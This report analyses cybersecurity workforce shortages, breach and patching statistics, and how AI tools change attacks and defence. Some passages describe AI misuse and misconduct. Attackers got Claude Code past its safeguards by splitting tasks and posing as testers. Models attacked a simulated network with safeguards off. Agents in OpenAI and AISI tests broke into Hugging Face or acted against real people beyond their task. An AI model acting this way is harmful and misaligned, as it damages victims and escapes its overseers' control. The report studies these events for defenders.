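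The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a public catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Verizon checked how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with these flaws.

| Flaws in CISA's catalogue | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Median number an organisation had to fix | 11 | 16 |
| Share fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |

The number of flaws rose by 45 per cent and the time to fix them by 34 per cent. A team of the same size could take longer because it had more flaws to fix, so these figures are not evidence that organisations lost staff or became careless.

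Analysis by Qualys, the security company that supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records, supports this reading. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) counts each flaw on each machine as a separate case. Cases rose by 78 per cent, from 295.8 million in 2024 to 527.3 million in 2025, and the share still open after 28 days rose from 27 to 35 per cent. By these figures, organisations closed about 216 million cases within 28 days in 2024 and 343 million in 2025, an increase of roughly 59 per cent that did not keep up with the growth in cases.

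Abbasi gives a median repair time of nine days, much shorter than Verizon's 43, probably because Qualys measures how long it takes to repair one machine, while Verizon measures how long an organisation takes to repair every affected machine. An attacker needs only one unrepaired machine, and the last few can take a long time to repair.

Abbasi concludes that gradually adding staff, tools or processes can't close the gap, and recommends automated repair. Qualys sells products for managing flaws. The published figures don't include how many people each organisation employed, so we can't tell from them what more staff would have achieved. Some of the growth may come from Qualys scanning more machines. Organisations would probably have to hire very quickly to keep up with a workload that grows by 78 per cent in a year.

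Attackers have become faster too. Google's threat researchers measure the average time from the release of a fix to the first known attack. Help Net Security reports that it fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven days in 2025. The negative figures mean that, on average, attacks began before the fix was released.

Prompt patching still helps, even if attackers first use exploited flaws an average of seven days before the fix. That average could come from one flaw used 60 days before its fix and another first used 46 days after. Prompt patching would have protected everyone from attacks on the second flaw. It would also have helped with the first, because attacks continue after a fix appears. At least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before Microsoft fixed it in July 2025, and at least three more began using it afterwards. A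 company that installed the fix at once was exposed only to the early groups. The average also counts only flaws that somebody exploited, so it is a poor guide to how urgent a typical fix is.

How much patching matters also depends on which breaches a study counts. Verizon and Mandiant both rank software flaws as the most common way in, but according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), IBM's study found phishing to be the most common for the fourth year running. The studies draw on different victims, so a company that resembles those in IBM's sample may gain more from training its help desk than from hiring someone to install updates.

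### What breach costs show about staffing

IBM's annual study is the usual source for the claim that a shortage of defenders costs money. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, collects the data, and IBM funds the study and analyses the results. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) put the average breach at $4.44 million. According to AICPA & CIMA's *Extortion attacks, security skills, and investments*, 48 per cent of organisations reported a lack of skilled security workers, and organisations with a high shortage of security skills averaged $5.22 million per breach, which is $780,000, or about 18 per cent, above the overall average. The difference from well-staffed organisations must be larger, since the overall average includes the understaffed ones.

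IBM's *The cybersecurity skills gap contributed to a USD 1.76 million increase* attributes an earlier difference to the shortage. This is plausible, since Sam Hector of IBM Security says in the article that teams without the right expertise take longer to sort alerts, which would give an intruder more time to do damage.

The comparison cannot establish this, though. A large bank may find it hard to recruit enough specialists and may also lose more in a breach because it has more customers. Old, complicated systems could also cause both problems. Managers who have just been through a disastrous breach may also be more likely to report that their team was too small. A better test would follow similar organisations before and after a hiring freeze that had nothing to do with security.

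IBM's study also includes only organisations that had a breach, so it provides some evidence of what a breach costs an understaffed company but none on whether understaffed companies have more breaches. The effect of understaffing on the number of breaches could be much bigger than its effect on their cost, as the barrier model suggests.

The same caution applies to the cost of slow response. IBM (2026) studied 602 breached organisations and found an average cost of $4.99 million. On average they took 183 days to discover a breach and 64 more to contain it. Breaches that lasted more than 200 days cost $5.65 million and shorter ones $4.32 million. SecureWorld attributes almost all of this difference to speed. But a breach that spreads through five countries will take longer to contain and cost more than one on a single laptop, even if the teams responding are equally skilled.

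IBM's findings suggest that many attackers need little skill to breach AI systems. Baker Donelson reports that 21 per cent of the breaches in the 2026 study involved AI systems, up from 13 per cent, and that 92 per cent of the organisations affected lacked proper controls on who could use those systems. IBM names two leading causes, at 27 per cent each: compromised applications, plug-ins or programming interfaces, and incorrect cloud settings. Whether the company used an open or a proprietary model made almost no difference, according to *92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* (Joos, 2026).

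The 92 per cent means more when compared with how common weak controls are overall. TechCentral.ie's *As data breaches grow costlier, ungoverned AI creates new risks* (2026) reports that only four in ten organisations limited access to their AI systems. If the two answers measure the same thing and both describe the whole sample, about 32 per cent of the organisations without limits had an AI breach (0.92 × 0.21 / 0.6), compared with about 4 per cent of those with limits (0.08 × 0.21 / 0.4).

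A difference that large probably exaggerates the benefit of limiting access. A company that has just had an AI breach has good reason to call its controls inadequate, and a company that limits access probably does many other things well. Even so, this is better evidence than the cost figures, because it compares how often AI breaches happened and the mechanism is direct. An attacker doesn't need to break into a system that anyone can open. IBM's researchers blame "basic enforcement gaps that don't even require attacker sophistication", which puts many of these breaches within reach of OC1 attackers.

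A shortage of AI specialists may not be the main cause of these breaches. An ordinary administrator can restrict who uses a chatbot, but only if they know it exists and have the time.

### Whether attackers need only one success

Security specialists often say that an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to stop every attack. If that were the whole truth, adding defenders would barely help. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) offer a way to test this by asking how the offence-defence balance changes when attackers and defenders both invest more.

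One of their models covers the search for unknown software flaws. A program has *N* flaws, the attacker's effort finds *A* of them and the defender's finds *D*. The two sides search independently, and a flaw that the defender has found is no use to the attacker. As long as neither side has found everything, the attacker can expect to have

*S* = *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

zero-days. The table applies the formula to a program with 100 flaws when both sides make the same effort.

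| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days the attacker can expect |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | about 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | about 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders put little effort into finding flaws, they mostly find different ones, so extra effort on both sides helps the attacker. Once each side has found more than half of the flaws, further effort helps the defender because it leaves fewer flaws that only the attacker knows. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where an army that is too small leaves gaps in its front line.

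In the model, one gap is enough for an attacker, yet the defender still wins at high levels of investment. The saying therefore describes a thinly staffed defence fairly well, but it doesn't always hold. The model's result depends on whether the defender can cover every point of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe think this is unlikely in missile defence, for example, where some interceptors always miss and adding missiles on both sides keeps helping the attacker.

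Software may not meet the condition either. The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, but AI companies change their code every day. It also assumes that every flaw defenders find gets fixed, although many organisations leave known flaws open. If defenders repair only a share *r* of the flaws they find, the formula becomes *S* = *A* × (1 − *rD*/*N*). If both sides find all 100 flaws and *r* is 0.26, borrowed from Verizon's figure for fully fixed flaws, the attacker can still use 74 flaws, compared with none in the original model. Defenders therefore cannot win through better searching alone if nobody has time to install the fixes.

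The saying also fits the start of an attack better than the rest of it. An attacker can try many ways in and needs only one to work. The attacker must then move through the network, find something valuable and get it out, and one effective barrier may stop this. The four-barrier model reverses the saying, since the attacker must pass every barrier and the defender needs only one to hold. The Cato Institute, a US think tank, also disputes the idea that offence is the best approach in cyberspace and says researchers have been confused about how to measure the balance between offence and defence.

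### More staff against criminals and against states

Extra staff would probably reduce crime more than espionage. Suppose a hired engineer restores the two broken barriers in the earlier example, raising the number of working barriers from two to four. If each barrier stops a criminal half the time, the criminal's chance of success falls from 25 to 6 per cent, a reduction of three quarters. If each barrier stops a state only one time in ten, the state's chance falls from 81 per cent (0.9²) to 66 per cent (0.9⁴), a reduction of less than a fifth.

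Criminals may give up on a company that becomes harder to attack, because they can attack another one instead. A company that hires a security engineer therefore benefits partly at the expense of other companies. A state that wants a particular model has no equivalent target to switch to. Most organisations, however, have more to fear from criminals, since Verizon attributes 88 per cent of breaches to people seeking money.

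More staff can still help against states by finding intruders sooner. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, the median espionage intrusion went undetected for 122 days, compared with 14 days for all intrusions. Intrusions that used a hidden program called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average. Many companies delete their activity records after 90 days, so their investigators could not see how the attackers had got in. Mandiant recommends keeping records for longer and searching regularly for signs of intruders without waiting for an alert. Keeping records mostly takes storage, but searching takes experienced people who can tell an administrator's normal work from a spy's use of the same tools, and whom employers find hardest to hire.

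Analysts alone would not bring a company to SL4 or SL5, which also require isolated networks and specialised hardware. Criminals' capabilities also sometimes overlap with those of states. The three flaws that attackers exploited most often in Mandiant's 2025 investigations were all zero-days, and criminal groups used some of them. Prompt patching would not have stopped those groups at first, because no patch existed yet, so good monitoring would have mattered more.

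### Protection that needs fewer experts

Companies can also reduce the amount of work that requires experts. In the backlog example, removing a faulty rule that produces 20 false alarms a day would stop the backlog from growing without hiring anyone. Mandiant recommends removing unused systems and giving staff a set of approved tools, which leaves less to monitor and makes unusual software easier to notice.

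Secure defaults let one vendor's engineers do work that thousands of customers would otherwise have to do. For example, a cloud service could refuse to put an AI server online without a login page. Secure defaults work best against OC1 and OC2 attackers, who depend on finding simple mistakes. But customers change settings that get in their way, as many people who run Ollama did. Vendors can make dangerous changes harder, for instance by requiring a second confirmation and closing the connection again after a day.

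A company that moves its systems to a cloud provider hands over physical security and much of the patching. IBM's 2026 figures are mixed on whether this makes data safer. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that 30 per cent of breaches involved data on a company's own premises, more than in any other location, but that these breaches were the cheapest, averaging $4.56 million compared with $5.38 million in the public cloud. These figures don't show which location is safer, because they don't account for how much data each one holds or how sensitive it is. The customer also remains responsible for deciding who can open what, and wrong cloud settings were one of the two leading causes of AI breaches. A company that moves to the cloud therefore still needs someone who understands permissions, though it may need fewer people overall.

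Shared warnings save each company from having to discover a threat alone. In 34 per cent of Mandiant's 2025 cases, the victim first learned of the intrusion from an outsider. CISA's catalogue, which had more than 1,500 entries by February 2026, lists flaws that attackers already use, so a small team can fix those before thousands of others. But organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the listed flaws, so a warning is of limited use without someone to act on it. Warnings can also arrive late, and Abbasi found 63.7 million cases in 2025 in which the best organisations repaired a flaw before CISA listed it. Doing that takes the judgement to predict what attackers will use next, a skill that a short-staffed company lacks.

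Pooled teams address the shortage more directly. Keeping one analyst on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. A small hospital cannot justify that for a few alerts a night, but ten hospitals could share the cost. Pooling also avoids wasted capacity. If four companies each receive 50 alerts a day and an analyst clears 40, each company needs two analysts, eight in all. If the companies pool their 200 alerts, five analysts can clear them.

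A shared security team knows each hospital less well than an in-house team would. It may not realise that a midnight login belongs to a surgeon on call, or may hesitate to disconnect a machine that could be keeping a patient alive. Each hospital therefore needs at least one person who knows its systems and has the authority to act when the shared team calls.

### Dependence on a few firms

All of these arrangements concentrate both skill and risk. Suppose 100 companies that defend themselves each have an independent 5 per cent chance of a serious breach in a year. On average, five will have one. If all 100 move to a single provider with a 1 per cent chance of a breach that reaches every customer, the average falls to one. But if that breach happens, it hits all 100 at once, and there may be too few incident responders to help them. Which arrangement is better depends on whether society can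 cope with 100 simultaneous failures, especially if the customers are hospitals.

The 1 per cent may not last, because a provider with 100 customers is a more valuable target than any one of them. A state that would never spend $10 million to break into a small clinic might spend it to break into a company that protects a thousand clinics. Concentrating customers under one provider therefore tends to help against criminals with limited skill, but it can make attacks more worthwhile for states unless the provider defends itself better than its customers needed to.

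Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that breaches involving a third party, such as a supplier, rose by 60 per cent, to 48 per cent of all breaches. Some of that increase may reflect companies using more suppliers. The attack on LiteLLM, for example, began with a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers had sensibly taken from a third party instead of building their own.

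Customers can limit the damage without hiring a full team. They can give a provider access only to the systems it monitors, keep copies of activity records where the provider cannot delete them, and store backups offline. Mandiant gives similar advice about backups because ransomware groups now seek out and destroy them before demanding money. A company should also restore its systems from those backups at least once without the provider's help, to learn which of its own staff could do it in an emergency.

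## How AI tools change skill on both sides

Hiring, pooling and outsourcing all divide up a limited supply of skilled people. AI tools could add to that supply, because an agent can sort alerts or look for flaws at any hour. But attackers can use the same tools, so a short-staffed company is better off only if AI reduces its team's workload faster than it strengthens its attackers.

### What uplift can mean

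The most direct way to measure uplift is to give two similar groups the same task, let only one use an AI tool, and compare the results. This could work for beginners attacking a practice network. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) points out that a realistic trial is practically impossible with the most capable attackers, OC5 teams. Trials also can't measure the effect of models that don't exist yet.

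Murray and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uplift. Suppose a gang attacks 100 small companies a year and breaks into five. If AI helps it break into ten of the 100, its efficacy has doubled. If AI instead helps it attack 200 and break into ten, its volume has doubled but its success rate is unchanged. If it starts breaking into large banks it would previously have left alone, it has gained target uplift, the kind closest to a move up RAND's scale.

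### A risk model built on RAND's levels

Murray and colleagues built nine scenarios, from an OC1 attacker who sends phishing emails to an OC5 espionage operation. In each one, the expected yearly loss is

loss = *N* × *a* × *p* × *d*,

where *N* is the number of attackers, *a* the attempts each makes in a year, *p* the probability that an attempt succeeds and *d* the damage from a success. With 50 gangs, 20 attempts each, a 5 per cent success rate and $200,000 of damage, the loss is $10 million. If AI raises all four factors by a fifth, the loss more than doubles, because 1.2⁴ is about 2.07.

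The model divides an attack into steps, such as getting in and moving between computers, and multiplies their probabilities of success because the attacker must complete all of them. An attack with ten steps that each work 80 per cent of the time succeeds in 11 per cent of attempts. If AI raises every step to 85 per cent, the attack succeeds in 20 per cent. A tool that slightly improves each step can therefore nearly double the attacker's chance of success.

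The researchers first estimated the factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no useful help, using incident data, past cases and expert review. They then used two sets of test problems to represent AI ability. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular problem. Finally, a computer simulation repeatedly drew values from the experts' ranges to produce a range of possible losses.

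With the best models of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios. They rose most in the OC1 phishing scenario, but the increases followed no steady pattern by attacker level, and none of the four factors explained most of the increase. The model did not clearly show ransomware gangs moving from small companies to large ones. For OC4 attacks on infrastructure, stronger AI led more attackers to target large facilities, but successful attacks grew less at large facilities than at small ones.

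Most of these results came from an AI model rather than human experts. Nine specialists estimated one scenario, OC3 ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, the researchers had the model play five invented experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers. The model also estimated the ransomware scenario, and there the specialists expected a far larger rise in risk than it did, in some cases more than ten times larger. The estimates for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low, unless the specialists were too pessimistic.

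The two scenarios in which losses fell, OC5 espionage and ransomware against large companies, are weak evidence that AI hinders skilled attackers. The simulated experts argued that current tools could mislead these attackers or slow them down, but they also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates. The narrower ranges left out some of the rare, very expensive attacks, which lowered the average.

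The phishing result has a different weakness, which is that neither set of test problems measures the main skill in that scenario, deceiving people. Murray and colleagues also left out combinations they thought unrealistic, such as an OC1 attacker against critical infrastructure, so the model could not have found a jump from the bottom of the scale to near the top. Defenders in the model never respond. The researchers justify this by saying that attackers will probably adopt AI faster, but that is part of what the model would ideally test.

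### An attack on a simulated company

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack simulated networks, called cyber ranges, by themselves. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved a much harder one.

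Zero Energy, a cyber range from AISI, imitates a company that does sensitive research. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no planted attack route. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models started with a network connection but no password, and had to obtain an administrator's credentials for the research systems. They ran experiments on the defences and built or repaired their own tools.

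| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which is strong evidence that it is reliable on this network, since a model with a 78 per cent success rate would succeed twelve times out of twelve only about once in 20 tries. But because all the runs used the same network, they are weak evidence of how often the model would succeed on others.

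A run that costs $168 and takes less than a day fits within the limits for OC1 on RAND's scale, but the work resembles that of the experienced professionals at OC3. The price covers only the use of the model, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that public users face, so an amateur would first have to get around them.

The test was also easier than a real attack. A mistake in the range's router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had turned off one Windows protection for technical reasons, and the machines lacked the latest updates. Most importantly, automatic protection was running but no security team was watching. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result was not evidence that a model could evade a capable team.

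This last limitation matters a great deal for a bank with analysts on duty all night, but much less for a company like the one in the earlier backlog example, where a new alert waits more than two weeks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports Haigh's view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and the two together might do better than either alone.

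### What AI did in real attacks, and what people did

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations. Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic’s AI to automate cyberattacks* reports that as many as four of the intrusions succeeded and that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People approved or stopped the important steps and questioned results that looked wrong. They had reason to, because Claude sometimes invented passwords (BNO News, *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks*, 2025).

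The hackers also had to get Claude to cooperate. They divided the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks and pretended to be testing security for the targets. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reports that no independent agency had confirmed the attribution and that China's embassy called it "unfounded speculation".

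If AI does a share *s* of the work, the same people can run up to 1/(1 − *s*) times as many operations. A share of 80 to 90 per cent would allow five to ten times as many, provided that the work left for people doesn't grow. A team that already knows how to attack governments could therefore run more operations without becoming any more skilled.

By late 2026, attackers no longer had to build such a system. A Chinese engineer released Artex in July as a free tool for testing an organisation's defences. It has no model of its own. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* describes it as a harness, meaning software that supplies a model with tools, a shared record of discoveries and a planner that divides work among several agents. The engineer withdrew it in October because of misuse, but copies still circulate.

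CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) documents a China-linked group's use of the AI tool Artex. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the group attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days. The Vanguard USA's *Vapor Panda used ARTEX AI on 140 targets* (2026) quotes a CrowdStrike executive as saying that a person at a keyboard typically sends up to 40 commands an hour, while Artex could exceed 1,500.

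The number of successful attacks is less certain. CrowdStrike confirmed that the intruders were active inside nine organisations, but told a reporter that about 140 had been compromised. The larger number includes cases in which CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence. The success rate could therefore be from about 4 to 70 per cent, and a rise in commands per hour does not necessarily mean that more attacks succeeded.

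The table separates the two kinds of work in four campaigns. The last two are an attack on schools and universities that the security firm Kaspersky investigated, and a mass theft of credentials described below.

| Campaign | What AI did | What people did or already had |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code, 2025 | Scanned networks, wrote attack code, sorted stolen data | Got around the safeguards, approved key steps, checked doubtful results |
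| Vapor Panda, 2026 | Planned tasks, chose commands, tried another route when one failed | Chose targets, gave instructions at decision points, supplied data from earlier leaks |
| Attack on schools and universities, 2026 | Mapped the network and took over administrator accounts in three to four days | Broke in by hand and spent about a day exploring |
| Theft of 50,000 secrets, 2026 | Automated parts of the work with six tools in fixed roles | Built the operation around a flaw that was already public |

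The human contribution could be decisive. When Vapor Panda attacked a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent keys from a 2022 copy of a mail server's records and another key from a 2024 leak. Without them, the agent would have had to find another way in. The victim could have removed this advantage by replacing its keys after the leaks.

*AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes the theft of passwords, tokens and keys from more than 400 organisations. The security firm CloudSEK recovered one of the attacker's logs, covering ten days. The attacker found websites through public logs of newly issued security certificates, checked which ones ran a common type of server software, and broke in through a flaw made public in December 2025. Installing the fix would have protected a company from this method. It is hard to say how much AI added, because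 criminals have long used ordinary scripts to search for exposed servers and check stolen keys.

AI can also help attackers cover the cost of using it. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports Amazon's finding that one campaign used stolen AI keys to run agents that searched for more keys. The price of using a model therefore hardly matters to these attackers.

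On 4 December 2026, the New York Times reported that US officials increasingly believed China-linked hackers had used Artex, an AI tool, to breach government systems. India TV News' *CIA, FBI systems allegedly breached by China-linked hackers using AI tool* lists the allegedly breached systems as an unclassified analysis platform that the CIA uses, the FBI's National Crime Information Center and systems at the Agriculture Department. Investigators had not established whether the intruders reached sensitive information. Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI* adds that Artex typically bombards its targets with attempts to exploit known, unpatched flaws. This reported method does not suggest an elite operation, despite the prominence of the victims.

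### Whether AI moves attackers up the scale

The FBI warned in November that Artex lets people with little expertise run complex attacks on many targets at once. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that some of these attacks went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

The best evidence for the FBI's view comes from South Korea. An attacker stole the personal data of about 67,000 people from financial institutions, and CrowdStrike thinks the attacker was probably one person in China. In a separate case, iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, most of them carried out with Artex. One person or a gang of seven would once have struggled to do so much so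 quickly. But the reports do not say how skilled these people were, so they don't show whether the tools made beginners capable or made talented attackers faster.

The US agency CISA says in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that such tools add speed and scale but do not change attackers' techniques or the flaws they target. A Google researcher told iTnews that there was no evidence yet of hacking without any human involvement.

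CISA's assessment seems to conflict with AISI's test, in which the models devised new techniques, but the difference may be due to the models used. AISI tested two of the strongest available, with their safeguards off. The FBI found that Artex users mostly choose DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and show no visible restrictions on this kind of work. Real attacks so far therefore reflect what weaker models can do, and CISA's assessment may stop being true once attackers get models like the ones AISI tested.

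So far, AI has clearly increased the number of attacks a given team can make. The least skilled attackers have probably gained skill too, since a harness supplies knowledge they lack. There is much less evidence that the most skilled attackers have improved. An OC5 operation also needs recruits, physical access and years of preparation, which no agent can currently provide.

### When no person is attacking

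In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for other developers. OpenAI had not intended this. In an AISI incident, agents with internet access went beyond their assigned task and took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this incident as one of several such cases across the sector.

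RAND's scale doesn't give a sensible grade for these incidents. Its first criterion is the number of people in an operation, and here no person was trying to attack the victim. Counting the testers would be misleading, and counting each agent as a person would be arbitrary, since one agent can start another in seconds. The developer owned the budget and computers but had no plan to use them for a break-in. Motives such as profit or espionage don't fit either.

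The Common Criteria's method works better because it scores what an attack required, regardless of who carried it out. The victim can still ask which flaw the agents used, how long they needed and what would have stopped them.

Most security measures keep intruders out, but a developer testing agents for dangerous abilities must also contain the agents. AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring runs as they happen. That monitoring needs people or systems that can recognise when an agent has strayed from its task, which adds to the demands on the same small group of specialists.

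### What defenders gain

Defenders can use AI to find flaws, repair them and sort alerts. Results on the first two vary widely. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) collects the best published scores as of February 2026. Agents detected 77.8 per cent of the flaws in one test set but only 12.9 per cent in another, and repaired 22.3 per cent in a test of security fixes. Models have improved considerably since then, but the gap between the two detection scores shows how much detection results depend on the test.

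Some developers have given defenders early access to strong models. The Blaze's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing, built around Claude Mythos, found thousands of serious flaws during its early preview, and that OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. One Glasswing partner, JPMorgan Chase, still suffered a cyberattack in November, although nobody has confirmed that AI was involved.

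The number of flaws found is a poor measure of protection, because a flaw remains dangerous until somebody fixes it and users install the fix. Suppose a software company receives eight reports a week and its engineers can deal with ten. If AI raises the number of reports to 40, the backlog grows by 30 a week. If AI also triples the engineers' speed, the backlog still grows by ten a week. Repair appears to have been the slower step already, since Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the known, exploited flaws they faced.

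Better discovery of flaws can harm people who install updates late. Google says attackers use language models to compare a patch with the old software and work out what it fixes. They can then look for that flaw on machines that don't have the patch yet. Hindustan Times reports that officials worry rushed fixes for flaws found by AI could cause outages, which gives careful administrators a reason to wait.

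Evidence on workload is thinner. In MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, an executive at the software firm Elastic says that two-thirds of security operations centres lose a day each week to combining data from separate tools. For a team of five, automating the task would free as much time as another full-time analyst would add if each analyst loses a day, but only 4 per cent of the team's time if they lose one day between them. Elastic sells tools for this work, and the figure is for time that AI might save rather than time it has saved.

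Reading alerts faster may not help much if a person still has to decide what to do. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) quotes the researcher Florian Roth, who points out that an alert may arrive in seconds but deciding to shut down an important system can still take an hour. CISA recommends naming in advance the people who may carry out approved emergency measures. This costs little and could save more time than a faster alert, though someone has to know which systems a hospital or factory can safely switch off.

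A wave of automated attacks could also overwhelm the outside experts that small organisations rely on. The Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) warns that, when attacks surge, some organisations may struggle to get immediate help from their preferred incident responders. Sharing experts works well when customers have emergencies at different times, which is less likely when a tool attacks 200 organisations in 11 days.

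### Junior work and future experts

Junior analysts usually start with routine alerts. The work is repetitive, so it suits AI, but it also teaches them what normal activity looks like. An analyst who has closed a thousand false alarms is better prepared to notice a real one. If AI takes over the routine cases, beginners may have to start with the difficult ones.

The effect on the supply of experts would appear late. Suppose a country has 4,000 experts, of whom 10 per cent leave each year. Employers hire 1,000 juniors a year, and 400 of them become experts after five years, so the total stays the same. Now suppose AI leads employers to halve junior hiring. Nothing changes for five years, and the companies save money. After that only 200 new experts arrive each year, and the total moves towards 2,000 according to

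*E*(*t*) = 2,000 + 2,000 × 0.9ᵗ,

where *t* is the number of years since the smaller groups began to arrive. Ten years after the hiring cut there are about 3,180 experts, a fifth fewer than at the start. Employers who then change their minds must wait another five years for the first additional experts.

No single company has much reason to prevent this, since a junior it trains may leave for a competitor. ISC2's survey of security professionals who use AI only weakly supports the concern, because almost as many respondents thought AI was creating entry-level roles as thought it was reducing the need for them. The survey also measured opinions about demand rather than the number of people hired.

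AI could also offset the loss. In the example, each remaining expert would need to do about 26 per cent more work to make up for the smaller number, which good tools might allow. Juniors may learn faster if a model explains each decision and gives them realistic attacks to practise on. If they only approve the model's conclusions, they will probably learn little and might not notice when it is wrong. An employer could have them judge a sample of alerts before seeing the AI's answer, which takes some time but keeps the training.

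### How long an attacker's advantage could last

Zhuo and colleagues argue that security has long depended on a shortage of skilled attackers, because an expert's time was too valuable to spend on a small company with unusual software. An attack is worth trying when *p* × *v* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of success, *v* the value of a success and *c* the cost of an attempt. If a success is worth $10,000 and an expert costs $5,000, the attack must work more than half the time. If an agent costs $100, it must work just over 1% of the time. Attackers can therefore afford to use agents that make up passwords and usually fail, so these failures do little to protect the victims.

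Roth likewise concludes that obscurity offers less protection now that it is practical for agents to examine the forgotten websites and old services that human experts used to ignore. He recommends removing every feature and connection that people don't need, which is one of the few defences that also reduces the workload of a small team.

Attackers could keep their advantage if defenders remain slower for reasons that AI doesn't affect, such as old equipment, approval procedures and suppliers that no longer issue updates. Zhuo and colleagues also expect safeguards on models to fail, since anyone who downloads a model can remove them. Even with low costs, though, a gang that breaks into 10,000 small companies still has to find something worth selling or persuade the owners to pay, and each extra batch of stolen data may lower the price of the rest.

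Others might see the present as a period of adjustment. The strongest models reach selected defenders before comparable ones reach most attackers. If that lead is nine months, defenders who need five months to find a flaw, fix it and get the fix installed will finish before most attackers can use such a model to find it. If installation alone takes a year, most attackers will have such a model while some systems are still unpatched. The length of the lead is uncertain, and companies that copy models could shorten it.

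Defenders may even end up ahead. A software company can run agents against its own code before release, with full access to the design and as many attempts as it can pay for, while an outsider has to work mostly without inside knowledge. Current attack tools also produce a lot of activity that defenders can detect. Ireland's cybersecurity agency expects them to trigger decoys, which are fake systems that no legitimate user would access. Attackers could slow their agents down in response, but they would lose some of the speed that makes the tools useful.

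Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to go further and train agents to attack, inside isolated and audited ranges, then use what they learn to build agents that can only defend. A reasonable objection is that an agent trained to attack would be worth stealing, and the incidents at OpenAI and AISI show that isolation can fail. The proposal is therefore safest when carried out by organisations that already have strong security, which also have the least trouble hiring experts. A small hospital would benefit mainly through its suppliers, and only if somebody at the hospital installs the updates or the supplier can install them.
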